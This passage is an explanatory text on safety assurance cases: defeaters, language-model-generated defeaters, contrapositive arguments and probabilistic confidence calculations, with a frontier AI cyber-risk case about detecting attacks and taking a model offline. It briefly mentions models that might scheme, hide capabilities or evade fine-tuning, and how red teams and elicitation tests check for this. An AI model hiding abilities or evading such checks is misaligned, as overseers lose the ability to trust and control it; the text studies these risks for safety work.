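- How: Exclude heavy rain from C1. Reopen the question when new images are available.

The researchers tried the cards on two systems from different fields and left user studies for later. Nobody has yet shown that the cards lead to better reviews, but they would at least help an engineer who inherits the cone case and wants to allow heavy rain again.

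Language models can produce defeaters in large numbers. In *CoDefeater* (2024), an early experiment, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the claims from two assurance cases, one for the protection system of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN and one for a drone battery. The model received one claim at a time and no other information about the systems. It fully matched more than half of the 123 defeaters that human analysts had listed, partly matched over a third and missed fewer than 15%. It also proposed five plausible new ones for the drone, including that it might have to dodge repeatedly, for example if birds attacked it. It did worst on defeaters that questioned an unstated assumption. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the miss rate is a poor guide to current models.

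The newest results concern the quality of AI-generated defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) used 171 of them, generated for a cruise control system and the CERN system. Two safety experts had rated, from 0 to 2, how well each defeater described the flaw, its place in the argument and the reason it mattered. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. It was lowest for the reasons given in the cruise control defeaters, where the experts agreed on 42 of 75.

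That value looks worse than it is, because one expert gave the top rating to 55 of those 75 reasons and the other to 50, so chance alone would make them agree on about 57%. Both thought that most of the reasons were specific and sensible, but they did not agree on which ones were not. A team would need agreement on those to discard poor defeaters.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the rating, using defeaters on which the experts had agreed. Among other things, the program measures how close a defeater is in meaning to the claim it attacks and to the rest of the safety case. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84 out of 1. A program like this could sort a long list of defeaters for human reviewers. But it was trained on the clearer examples, and a well-written defeater can still be false, so a high rating is not evidence of a real flaw.

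Rohlinger and colleagues also cite Graydon's criticism that this line of research treats hazards and failure conditions as defeaters, although they are different from flaws in the logic. A drone battery that comes loose in flight is a hazard that a hazard analysis should already have found. The flaw in the argument is the unsupported claim that the hazard analysis was complete. A language model that lists a hundred ways for a battery to fail may help with the hazard analysis and still overlook that flaw. Reviewing a whole argument is a newer use of these models, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) found no earlier language-model method that automated the review of assurance cases.

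### How the search fails

A list of defeaters is never complete, so reviewers have to decide when to stop, and they may stop when time runs out. Gohar and colleagues note in their taxonomy that some organisations carry out only one round of review. Comparing the lists of two reviewers who work separately gives a rough estimate of how many defeaters are missing. If one finds 12 and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, the second has found half of the first one's list. If the second reviewer has also found about half of all the defeaters, there are about 20 in total, of which the two have found 16. The method assumes that each reviewer is as likely to find one defeater as another.

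Reviewers can also fill the list with trivial doubts that are easy to raise and resolve. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar and colleagues warn against frivolous challenges and against gaming the process to make a case look well tested. They ask for a written reason, a scope and a severity for each defeater. From these records, a reader can see that the first team in the cone example resolved eight minor doubts and left the two serious ones unresolved.

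Reviewers have more trouble detecting blind spots they share with the author. If everyone on the team assumes that cones stand upright, nobody will ask about fallen ones. Two reviewers with the same blind spots will also find mostly the same doubts, so the estimate of how many they missed will be too low. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* therefore recommends bringing in people from outside the developer whose explicit task is to find flaws. A language model that sees only the text of a claim may accept the assumptions built into it, as GPT-3.5 did. A developer who uses the same model to write and criticise the argument runs a similar risk.

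In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby, like Hawkins, want developers to challenge their own case as they build it, for example by writing a countercase, which argues for the opposite of the top claim. The person writing it has to look for evidence that the cone detector is unsafe, and fallen cones would be an obvious place to start.

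## Arguing that a system is unsafe: contrapositive arguments

If a developer tests the detector on fallen cones and it misses most of them, the result may only weaken the case for safety, or it may show that the detector is unsafe. To show that a system is unsafe, an assessor needs an argument of this form:

1. If the system were safe enough, condition N would hold.
2. N does not hold.
3. Therefore the system is not safe enough.

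"If N does not hold, the system is not safe enough" is the contrapositive of line 1. The two statements are logically equivalent, so anyone who accepts one must accept the other. Safety engineers use other names for arguments of this form, such as counter-cases and exact defeaters.

N has to be a condition without which the system cannot be safe. For the cone detector, N could be that it recognises a row of cones closing the car's lane in clear daylight. If the detector misses such a row in nine out of ten approaches on a test track, then G1, the claim that the detector is safe enough for Construction Zone Assist, is false, even if average recall is 95.66%. The developers could reply that N is not necessary, because a radar would stop the car anyway, or that the trials were faulty.

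### Unproven claims and refuted claims

This argument is easy to confuse with a fallacy called denying the antecedent: "If the cone test was sound, the detector finds at least 95% of the cones. The test was not sound, because the testers ran an older version of the network. Therefore the detector finds fewer than 95%." The conclusion doesn't follow, since the new version may be better than the old one. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a system that is safe as long as one of its two subsystems works. Proof that one subsystem has failed refutes the claim that both work, but not the claim that the system is safe.

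For this reason, under their rules a false lower claim makes the higher claim unsupported, never false. Logically, the higher claim can be inferred to be false only when it is true if and only if all the lower claims are. Even then, Bloomfield and colleagues want the safety case's author to state the negation openly, as an exact defeater.

In *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024) treat necessity as a matter of degree. They ask how strongly one should believe that a system meets its safety requirements if its assumptions hold, and how strongly if they fail. Their example is a function that classifies construction signs and relies on a working camera. If the camera fails, the function should detect the fault and switch off. If it did so 99 times out of 100, a camera fault would be poor evidence of danger. The working camera would be strictly necessary only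 if the function could never meet its requirements without it.

The same distinction applies to frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an inability argument, which claims that a model is safe because it does not cross any of several capability thresholds. If a new model crosses one, the developer can no longer use that argument, but the model may still be safe if the developer can show that its safeguards are strong enough. Crossing the threshold would refute the safety claim only if no safeguard could make up for the capability.

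A regulator can refuse approval without showing that a system is dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that if the top claim is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", an unsupported result means the same in practice as a false one. But the developers need to know which it is, because better evidence can establish an unsupported claim but not a false one. GSN diagrams show a refuted goal with a large cross but have no separate value for "unsupported", so the reader has to look at the challenge itself to tell which applies.

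### Tracing a failure back to a false claim

Contrapositive reasoning can also guide an investigation. If several lower claims together imply the top claim, and operating experience shows that the top claim is false, at least one of the lower claims is false.

Suppose a revised cone case supports G1 with three claims: the detector finds at least 95% of the cones, it finds the cones beside the car's lane, and the function switches itself off in heavy rain. Before release, the assessors gave these claims a 1%, 4% and 10% chance of being false, respectively. If the doubts are independent and any false claim would make G1 false, the chance that G1 is false is 14.5% (1 − 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.90). Once investigators know that G1 is false, the chance that the heavy-rain claim is false rises from 10% to 69% (0.10 / 0.145). The chance rises to 28% for the claim about cones beside the lane and to 7% for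 the claim about finding 95% of the cones. These figures add up to more than 100% because several claims may be false at once. Without further evidence, the investigators should check the heavy-rain claim first.

This works only if the lower claims imply the top claim. In an inductive step, the lower claims may all be true and the top claim false, so the step itself may be at fault. Bloomfield and colleagues address this by stating the missing condition as a side claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* includes an example from an argument that an AI system poses no risk from novel cyberattacks. Three sub-claims about an attacker's activities imply the claim above them only when combined with a side claim that the activities follow one another without delay. If the upper claim turned out to be false, investigators would have four claims to check.

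Investigators should also check whether the failure happened in conditions that the safety case covers. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) expresses the safety requirement as a contract in which the output must satisfy the guarantees for every input that satisfies the assumptions. Missing a cone in snow does not violate the cone detector's contract, because context C1 excludes snow. Investigators should instead ask why the car was using the detector in snow.

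### Why one accident does not refute a rate

Because Burton's contract covers every input, a single failure under the stated assumptions refutes it. Hawkins gives a similar example, in which one past failure of a certain type refutes the claim that this type of failure is impossible.

But nobody can prove such a contract for every input to a neural network, and some errors will remain. Burton therefore replaces it with a minimum probability that the guarantees hold when the assumptions do, taking into account how often each input occurs. This claim allows some failures, so a single failure cannot refute it.

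Suppose the developers claim at most one collision per 10,000 road works, and a collision happens within the first 1,000. Even if the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of at least one collision in 1,000 road works would be almost 10%. The chance of three or more would be only about 1 in 6,500, so three collisions would be much stronger evidence against the claim. A single collision can still refute a narrower claim, such as that the car always brakes for a closed lane.

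### Twelve misses in a hundred cones

Most evidence against a safety claim makes it less likely without strictly contradicting it. Arguments from such evidence need more care, because "if the system is safe, N will probably hold" has no valid contrapositive. For example, suppose 99% of drives with a safe detector pass without incident, and 98% of drives with an unsafe one. An incident is unlikely with a safe detector, but only twice as likely with an unsafe one. An assessor who was 90% confident that the detector was safe should still be about 82% confident after one incident. Contraposition is not automatic in formal theories of argument either. *ABA+* (2016), a system for reasoning from assumptions that can be overturned, makes it a separate principle that a set of arguments may satisfy or violate.

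Now suppose that engineers check 100 cones on the road and find that the detector missed 12 or more. If its true recall is 95%, the probability of this result is 0.43%. If its true recall is 90%, the probability is 29.7%. An assessor who began with 90% confidence in the first hypothesis and 10% in the second should now have this much confidence in the first:

0.9 × 0.00427 / (0.9 × 0.00427 + 0.1 × 0.297) ≈ 0.11

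Confidence in a recall of 95% has fallen from 90% to about 11%. The 11% figure is right for an assessor who knows only that the number of misses reached an alarm level of 12. If the assessor knows that there were exactly 12 misses, the probabilities to compare are 0.28% and 9.9%, and confidence falls only to about 20%. Confidence falls further in the first case because "12 or more" includes results such as 15 or 20 misses, which would have been much stronger evidence against the claim.

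The answer also depends on what recall the detector would have if the 95% figure were wrong. The table varies only this recall and keeps the starting confidence at 90%.

| Alternative recall | Confidence in 95% after "12 or more" misses | Confidence in 95% after exactly 12 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 70% | 72% |
| 90% | 11% | 20% |
| 80% | 4% | 66% |

Twelve misses are only weak evidence for 94% recall over 95%, because a detector with 94% recall would rarely miss that many either. A detector with 80% recall would miss 20 on average, so exactly 12 misses would be surprising for it too, which is why confidence in 95% is still 66%. An alternative of 88% fits the count best, and even that lowers confidence in 95% only to 17%. An assessor who knows the exact count but reports 4% in the last row has therefore badly overstated the evidence against 95%.

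The starting confidence also matters. An assessor who began at 99% would still be 74% confident after exactly 12 misses if the alternative was a recall of 90%. The earlier test gives some reason to start high. With a recall of 90%, the detector would have missed 244 of the 2,440 test cones on average, but it missed only 106, and chance is not a plausible explanation for that gap. Anyone who believes the recall is 90% must therefore also believe that something is wrong with the test, for example that its images do not represent the road (CC3) or that it used a different configuration from the one in the car (CC1). The 12 misses are a reason to examine those two claims first.

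All these figures assume that the detector misses each cone independently of the others. But cones stand in rows, and one parked lorry can hide several of them. Suppose the 100 cones form 25 groups of four, and the detector either finds or misses each whole group. Twelve missed cones are then three missed groups. With a recall of 95%, the probability of missing three or more groups is about 13% instead of 0.43%, and confidence after exactly three missed groups is 79% instead of 20%.

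The engineers may also have checked all 100 cones in the same conditions. In *CUBICS*, Herd and colleagues argue that a single failure rate rarely fits a machine-learning component, and they assume a roughly constant rate only within one situation, such as rain at night. If a fifth of all cones are seen at night and the detector finds 88% of those, it can still find 95% overall by finding 96.75% of the rest. Twelve misses in 100 cones at night would then be normal, even though G2 is true. The misses would still be strong evidence against using the detector at night.

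Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "counter-evidence" for evidence that contradicts the claim it was meant to support. One measure they suggest is to divide the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false, then take the logarithm. For exactly 12 independent misses, with 90% as the alternative, this is log₁₀(0.0028 / 0.099), or about −1.5. If the value is strongly negative, they assess the claim as false, provided that the measurement is sound. Assessors should therefore confirm that the 12 cones were there before they declare G2 refuted.

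### Counter-cases and exact defeaters

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) recommend writing a counter-case to find sources of doubt. For the cone detector, its top claim would be "The cone detector is not safe enough for use in Construction Zone Assist", and the lower claims would be separate reasons to believe it. For instance, the detector may fail to recognise a closed lane, or it may miss fallen cones that nothing else in the car would detect.

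All the lower claims in a safety case must normally be true, whereas one true claim is enough in a counter-case if it implies that the system is unsafe. Someone writing a counter-case can therefore concentrate on the most promising reason and ignore the rest.

A failed counter-case does not show that the system is safe. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' rule for such a list of alternatives, the claim of danger is true if any item is true, and otherwise unsupported. Disproving every item would not make the claim false, because there could be a reason nobody listed. To conclude that the detector is safe, the developers must also show that the list is complete, which is often the hardest part.

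An exact defeater of G2 would be "The detector finds fewer than 95% of the cones". "The detector misses most fallen cones" is an ordinary defeater, since G2 could still be true if fallen cones were rare enough. Software cannot easily distinguish the two kinds when they are written in everyday language, so Bloomfield and colleagues have the author mark a defeater as exact. Marking an ordinary defeater as exact can be dangerous. If an author did this with the statement about fallen cones, evidence that the detector finds fallen cones would make G2 count as true, even if the detector missed a tenth of the upright ones.

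Hawkins asks developers to challenge each level of their argument by looking for ways the system may not be safe. He is responding partly to Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, who argues that they encourage confirmation bias. In the infusion pump example, he finds that the materials in earlier pumps had caused allergic reactions, a hazard missing from the new pump's hazard log.

This refutes the claim that the log is complete. It does not show that the pump is unsafe, because its materials may be harmless to patients. Hawkins therefore adds the hazard to the log and adds a new claim to the argument, which the developers then have to support. If tests showed that the materials caused serious reactions in many patients, the developers would have a contrapositive argument that the pump is unsafe.

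### When an attempt to show danger fails

Suppose engineers try to prove that the detector is poor at finding fallen cones. They lay 20 on a test track, and the detector finds all of them. A detector that missed half of all fallen cones would have about one chance in a million of finding all 20, so the test rules out a weakness that large. But a detector that missed one in ten would find all 20 about 12% of the time, and one that missed one in twenty would do so about 36% of the time. The test is therefore much stronger evidence against a large weakness than against a small one. If the 20 cones all lay in the same position, the test rules out a large weakness only for that position.

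Frontier AI developers rely more heavily on failed attempts. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes a standard inability argument. A red team, which plays the attacker, identifies strategies that could lead to a catastrophe. The red team then designs proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them could not carry out the strategies either. Finally, the developers show that the system fails at these tasks even after fine-tuning (further training) on them.

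This is a contrapositive argument for safety: if the system could carry out the strategy, it could do the proxy task; it cannot do the task; therefore it cannot carry out the strategy. Both premises can be challenged. A user might find a route to the same harm that does not require the task, or a strategy that the red team overlooked. The system might also be able to do the task even though the developers failed to elicit that ability, so *Safety Cases* requires evidence that fine-tuning reliably elicits such abilities. Developers can get this evidence by hiding a known ability in a test model and checking whether the same fine-tuning recovers it. If the system succeeds at the task, the developers can no longer use this argument for safety, but they have not shown that the system could carry out the whole strategy.

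## Calculating confidence with probabilities

Once reviewers have judged an argument sound, an assessor can calculate a probability for its top claim. The assessor estimates the probability of each of the lowest claims, then combines these estimates step by step up the argument.

### Numbers for the lowest claims

For a claim C and evidence E, the assessor needs P(C | E), the probability that the claim is true given the evidence. For the cone test, the assessor can calculate much of this with statistics. Suppose the assessor starts by treating every value of the detector's recall from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the detector then finds 2,334 of 2,440 cones, the probability that its true recall is at least 95% is about 93%. No formula gives a similar figure for CC3, the claim that the test images are representative. An expert has to estimate it from the survey of road works, and a second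 expert may well choose a different number.

The probability should be for the claim that the argument relies on, which may differ from the claim that the measurement establishes. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates this with American aircraft returning from combat in the Second World War. Their fuselages had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot and their engines only 1.11, but the statistician Abraham Wald recommended armouring the engines because aircraft with heavy engine damage had not come back to be counted. Although the counts deserved nearly complete confidence, they did not justify putting the extra armour on the fuselage. A developer who tests the cone detector only on recordings of uneventful drives risks the same mistake.

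### How much the evidence adds

A high P(C | E) does not show that the evidence is any good, since the claim may have been just as probable without it. Confirmation measures express what the evidence contributes. Two of them are:

- Keynes's measure: log [P(C | E) / P(C)]
- Good's measure: log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Good's measure, which gave −1.5 for the 12 missed cones, comes from his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. It also equals the logarithm of the ratio of the claim's odds after the evidence to its odds before. Both measures are zero when the evidence is irrelevant.

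Keynes's and Good's measures can rank evidence differently. If a report raises an expert's confidence in a claim from 50% to 90%, Keynes's measure is log₁₀ 1.8, or 0.26, and Good's is log₁₀ 9, or 0.95. If another report raises confidence in a different claim from 90% to 99%, Keynes's measure is only 0.04, but Good's is 1.04. Good's measure seems better suited to safety claims that are already probable, because it reflects the fall in doubt from 10% to 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to use several measures, since each requires a different judgement from the assessor, and they do not set a general threshold.

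The same reasoning helps developers choose a second test. Suppose they are 75% confident in G2 after the first test. A repeat at the same road works would succeed 99% of the time if G2 is true and 91% of the time if it is false, because any flaw in the choice of sites would affect both tests. Success would raise confidence only to 77%. A test at new sites might succeed 98% of the time if G2 is true and 26% of the time if it is false, and success would raise confidence to 92%. The best second test is therefore one that, even given the first result, would be unlikely to succeed if the claim were false.

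### The product rule and the sum of doubts

Suppose that a higher claim follows if all the claims below it are true, and that these have probabilities p₁ to pₙ. There are two simple ways to combine them:

- Product rule: confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- Sum of doubts: confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

The product rule requires the claims to be independent, meaning that learning that one is false would not change the probability of the others. The sum of doubts works without this assumption, because the probability that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. If the doubts add up to more than 1, the lower bound on confidence is zero and provides no information.

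In the cone case, an assessor might use the 93% from the test and assign 99% to CC1 (same configuration), 97% to CC2 (correct labels), 90% to CC3 (representative images), 99% to CC4 (independent test set) and 95% to CC5 (enough hidden cones). All of these figures except the 93% are illustrative. Their product is about 76%. The doubts of 7, 1, 3, 10, 1 and 5 percentage points add up to 27, so the bound is 73%.

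The product rule and the sum of doubts always give similar results when the doubts are small, but whether the doubts are independent matters much more when they are larger. Seven claims at 90% each give 48% by the product rule and at least 30% by the sum of doubts. If all seven doubts had the same cause, so that the claims were either all true or all false, the answer would be 90%. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby expect reasonable estimates to lie between the results of the two rules, but doubts with a shared cause can push the true value above both.

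Both rules give the probability that everything the argument relies on is true. The top claim might be true even if one of those things is false, just as a system with one failed subsystem may still be safe. A calculated confidence of 20% therefore does not mean that the system is 80% likely to be dangerous.

### Seven components of a cyberattack argument

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied both rules to a safety case for the claim that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it cannot materially help attackers. They used Assurance 2.0 to expand a published template for this kind of case. Their calculation covers one fragment, on new types of attack that nobody can test for in advance. The claim in this fragment is that the developer would need at most seven days to detect such an attack and take the model offline.

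Three claims support this. Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within five days of detection, and the model goes offline within one day of the top claim becoming false. Each claim has evidence and a side claim about that evidence, such as that a shutdown drill was realistic. The claim that the three activities follow one another without delay brings the total to seven components.

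Barrett and colleagues first tried illustrative values. They gave the three items of evidence 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, their side claims 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, and the claim about delays 0.8. The product is 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the other rule gives zero.

They then asked what it would take to reach 95%. If all seven components have the same probability p, the calculations are:

- Product rule: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.99270
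- Sum of doubts: 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p = 6.95 / 7 ≈ 0.99286

Each component needs about 99.3% confidence under either rule. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure executives would switch off a profitable model within a day. A case with 100 components would need about 99.95% for each. Barrett and colleagues add that even 95% confidence in the top-level claim might be too low for very serious harms, and that no standard yet tells frontier AI developers how much confidence is enough.

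They list independence as an assumption of both rules, although only the product rule needs it. They also explain that independence is doubtful here because the same staff and budget may serve monitoring, revision and shutdown. To address this, they suggest supporting a claim with several different arguments, or including a probability in the top claim, such as a limit on the chance of losses above a stated sum.

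### A panel of language models

Many of the lowest claims in such a case are predictions about what people will do. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts to estimate them, so they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Their panel was 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. They stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final average gave more weight to panel members whose answers varied little between rounds.

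To validate its forecasts, the panel was tested on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The questions were published after the model's knowledge cutoff in October 2023, and their outcomes were known by the time of the test. The panel's forecasts were less extreme than those of Metaculus users and better calibrated, meaning that events forecast at 70%, for example, happened closer to 70% of the time. When panel members disagreed more, the panel's forecast was more likely to be wrong, though this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

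An assessor needs more than calibration. If 40% of the questions had the answer yes, a forecaster who said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell likely events from unlikely ones. Performance on general forecasting questions is also weak evidence of whether a panel can judge a company's shutdown procedure.

Barrett and colleagues then had the panel estimate the probability that each of the template's eight defeaters was justified. Seven received between 62% and 73%, including the possibility that serious attacks stay undisclosed. The eighth, that models might scheme and evade fine-tuning, received 19%. Over ten runs, the standard deviations were between 4 and 7 points. The method is therefore repeatable, but 50 copies of one model can all make the same error. The figures are also too close to show which of the seven defeaters is most serious. If the eight were independent,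 the chance that none was justified would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to deal with most of them before relying on the case.

### Which doubt to resolve first

Doubts about the reasoning come first in Barrett and colleagues' ranking, followed by those that would force the largest changes to the system or the argument. They rank the rest by a score:

(probability that the doubt is justified + gain in top-level confidence if it is refuted) / effort

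All three inputs run from 0 to 1, and a team can give them different weights. In the example, the first doubt is that past attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks. It has a probability of 0.75 and an effort of 0.6, and refuting it would raise confidence by 0.08, from 0.17 to 0.25. Its score is (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38. The second doubt is that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. Its score is lower, at (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8, or 0.85, so the team should investigate the unnoticed attacks first.

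Adding the probability and the gain is questionable. A doubt with a probability of 0.9, no effect on the top claim, and the same effort as the first doubt would score 1.5 and go to the top of the list. Multiplying them would avoid this. Barrett and colleagues notice that the gains are about ten times smaller than the probabilities and advise teams to check how much the weights affect the order.

### What to tell executives

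The executive who decides on release may have little technical background, so Barrett and colleagues recommend a chart that rates at least the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the agreement among independent reviewers, and the calculated confidence. A short text should explain the chart and define terms such as "unacceptable risk" with numbers. They prefer to say that a harm has a 10% chance of happening than a 90% chance of not happening, because the second wording can encourage people to take risks. They also advise developers to test the chart on its intended readers without the designers present. In their example, the calculated confidence is low, and they expect an executive to ask why.

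### Choosing a rule to fit the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend the product rule or the sum of doubts for general use. Both rules ignore the reason why an argument has several lower claims. The new method asks how much of the doubt about the higher claim the lower ones remove, and uses a different formula for each kind of argument. For three claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, the results are:

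| Relation between the lower claims | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | at least 55% |
| All needed, independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| Each depends on the ones before | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk (50%, 30%, 20%) | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| One covers everything the others cover | Highest value | 90% |
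| Independent arguments for the same claim | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 99.7% |

In the third row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the probabilities of the later claims given that the earlier ones are true. The results in the table range from 55% to 99.7%, so choosing the wrong rule can cause a much larger error than misjudging one input by a few percentage points.

Barrett and colleagues' fragment belongs in the third row. The claim about revising the safety case presupposes that the developer has detected the attack, and the claim about shutdown presupposes both earlier steps. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore conclude that multiplying was right here and did not require assuming independence. The fragment's result remains low under the new method.

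For independent arguments, they use the example of a program that must contain no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence and automated analysis of the code gives 90%, so the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. They then multiply the resulting 99.5% by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are independent, and get 89.6%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone because it counts nothing for the case where the methods are not independent, even though the developers would still have the test. Counting 95% for that case gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

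A manager could also easily mistake the weighted average for the probability that the system copes with everything. In another example, two hazards and their combination account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, with confidence of 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 90.5%, which describes how much of the overall risk the developers have dealt with. A top claim that the system copes with all three can't be more probable than the weakest of them, at 80%.

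### Bayesian networks

When claims depend on each other in more complicated ways, an assessor can draw a Bayesian network. Each node represents something uncertain, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first, its parent. The assessor gives each node without parents a starting probability, and gives every other node a table with a probability for each combination of its parents' states. Software then calculates how learning about one node changes the probabilities of the others.

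The safety engineers Hobbs and Lloyd build the network directly and let it stand for the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby start with a written argument and use networks only for steps with complex dependencies. In their example, testers check a program against a specification, using an oracle, which is the procedure that decides whether each output is right. The test result has two parents, the program and the oracle. The probability of passing is:

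| | Oracle correct | Oracle faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Program correct | 100% | 50% |
| Program incorrect | 5% | 30% |

The program and the oracle both depend on the specification, which has a 99% chance of being correct. If the specification is correct, the program has a 99% chance of being correct and the oracle a 95% chance. If the specification is wrong, these chances fall to 50% and 2%.

To find the chance that an incorrect program passes, the assessor first works out where incorrect programs come from:

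1. The specification is correct and the program is not: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.
2. The specification is wrong and so is the program: 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0050.
3. Among these incorrect programs, the oracle is correct with probability (0.0099 × 0.95 + 0.0050 × 0.02) / 0.0149 ≈ 0.64.
4. An incorrect program therefore passes with probability 0.64 × 0.05 + 0.36 × 0.30 ≈ 0.14.

The report's figure of 33% does not follow from its own table. An assessor who treated the program and the oracle as independent would get 6.5%, less than half the correct value. A wrong specification tends to make both faulty, so the oracle is most likely to be faulty when the program is, which is when testers need it.

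A pass raises confidence that the program is correct from 98.5% to 99.8%. After a fail, the program is still 68% likely to be correct, because a faulty oracle is more likely to be the cause. The developers should therefore improve the oracle before they spend more on testing.

Large tables are hard to fill in. A node with two yes-or-no parents needs four probabilities, but one with ten needs 1,024. A common shortcut, the noisy-OR, needs only one strength for each parent and a "leak", the probability that the node is true even when no parent is. With strengths of 0.9 and 0.6 and a leak of 0.1, the probability when both parents are true is 1 − (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.9), or 96.4%. The shortcut assumes that each parent works independently of the others, as does the last row of the table of rules.

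Software cannot derive a good network from the argument diagram alone. A GSN diagram links the program and the oracle to a shared specification only if its author thinks to add the link. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the probabilities in their example were "plucked from the air", and they value such a network mainly for making assessors think about dependencies.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

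Confidence in a system usually rests on its record of operation as well as its safety case. Suppose the system has run for n hours without failing, and the assessor knows nothing else about it. If the assessor initially considers every failure probability per hour equally likely, the chance of another n hours without failure is (n + 1) / (2n + 1), or about 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that tests alone would therefore have to run for about 115,000 years to support a rate of one failure per billion hours, the level that regulators expect for catastrophic failures of commercial aircraft.

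The picture changes if the assessor already has some confidence, p, that the system contains no critical faults. A system without such faults will survive any number of hours. A faulty one has some probability x of surviving n hours, and x² of surviving 2n. After n hours without failure, the probability of n more is:

[p + (1 − p)x²] / [p + (1 − p)x]

Nobody knows x, because nobody knows how often a hypothetical fault would cause a failure. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the least favourable value. As *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* defines the method, it finds the weakest support that any starting belief could give the claim while still agreeing with what the assessor can justify. Here, setting the derivative to zero gives:

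x = √p / (1 + √p), and a minimum probability of 2√p / (1 + √p)

For p = 0.95, √p is 0.9747, so the worst case is 1.9494 / 1.9747, or about 98.7%. The corresponding x is 0.49, so the fault has roughly an even chance of causing a failure in the first n hours. A fault that caused failures more often would probably have caused one already, and one that caused them less often would probably not cause any in the next n hours either.

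The worst case for another 10n hours is about 96.4%, and it never drops below 95% however long the period. With a starting confidence of 90%, the worst case for n more hours is 97.4%, and with 50% it is 83%. Operators can also proceed in stages, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest for aircraft. Test flights justify operating a small fleet for the first few months, and the experience from those months then justifies operating more aircraft for longer.

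Much depends on p, which has to come from the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby want it to be above 90% and concede that this will be hard to reach with the product rule or the sum of doubts. They expect people to judge the case as a whole instead. The simple form of the approach fails for the cone detector, which is known to miss cones, so nobody can claim that it has no faults. As p approaches zero, the worst case does too. A variant replaces "no faults" with "no faults, or only faults with a minuscule probability of failure". It might suit a claim about collisions, if the rest of the car can make up for missed cones, but not a claim about the detector alone.

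The formula also assumes that failures in different hours are independent once the failure rate is fixed. A thousand hours of driving past the same ten road works provide much less evidence than a thousand hours past different ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives worst cases without this assumption. These depend on the order of the results, such as whether two failures occurred in a row. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) keeps the assumption of independent runs but derives the worst-case probability of failure-free future operation over a whole collection of inference problems.

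### Long arguments and invented numbers

Calculated confidence in the top claim can be low even when the evidence is strong, if the argument depends on many claims. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument in which every claim rests on four others and every claim at the bottom has 99% confidence. By the product rule, confidence in the top claim is 96% with one level of argument, 85% with two, 53% with three and 8% with four, when there are 256 claims at the bottom. By the sum of doubts, it falls to zero with four levels.

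A developer could therefore raise the result by leaving claims out. If the cone case did not mention CC3, its product would rise from 76% to 84%, even though nobody had learned anything new about the images. A fair comparison would lower confidence in the shorter argument because of the larger gap in its reasoning. Breaking one large step into several small ones can make each much easier to justify, and Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the result for this. The adjustment depends on judgement, so two assessors can start from the same evidence and report different confidence levels.

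Invented inputs are harder to detect, since a guess of 0.97 looks the same as a measured 0.97. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. Words can mislead too, and Bloomfield and Rushby also mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, where decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" differently. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

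Despite these problems, a rough figure can prevent managers from trusting a very small failure probability too readily. Suppose a safety case concludes that the chance of a serious accident in a year is one in a million, and assessors are 99% confident in the case. If the case is wrong, they think the chance could be one in a hundred. The overall risk is then:

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

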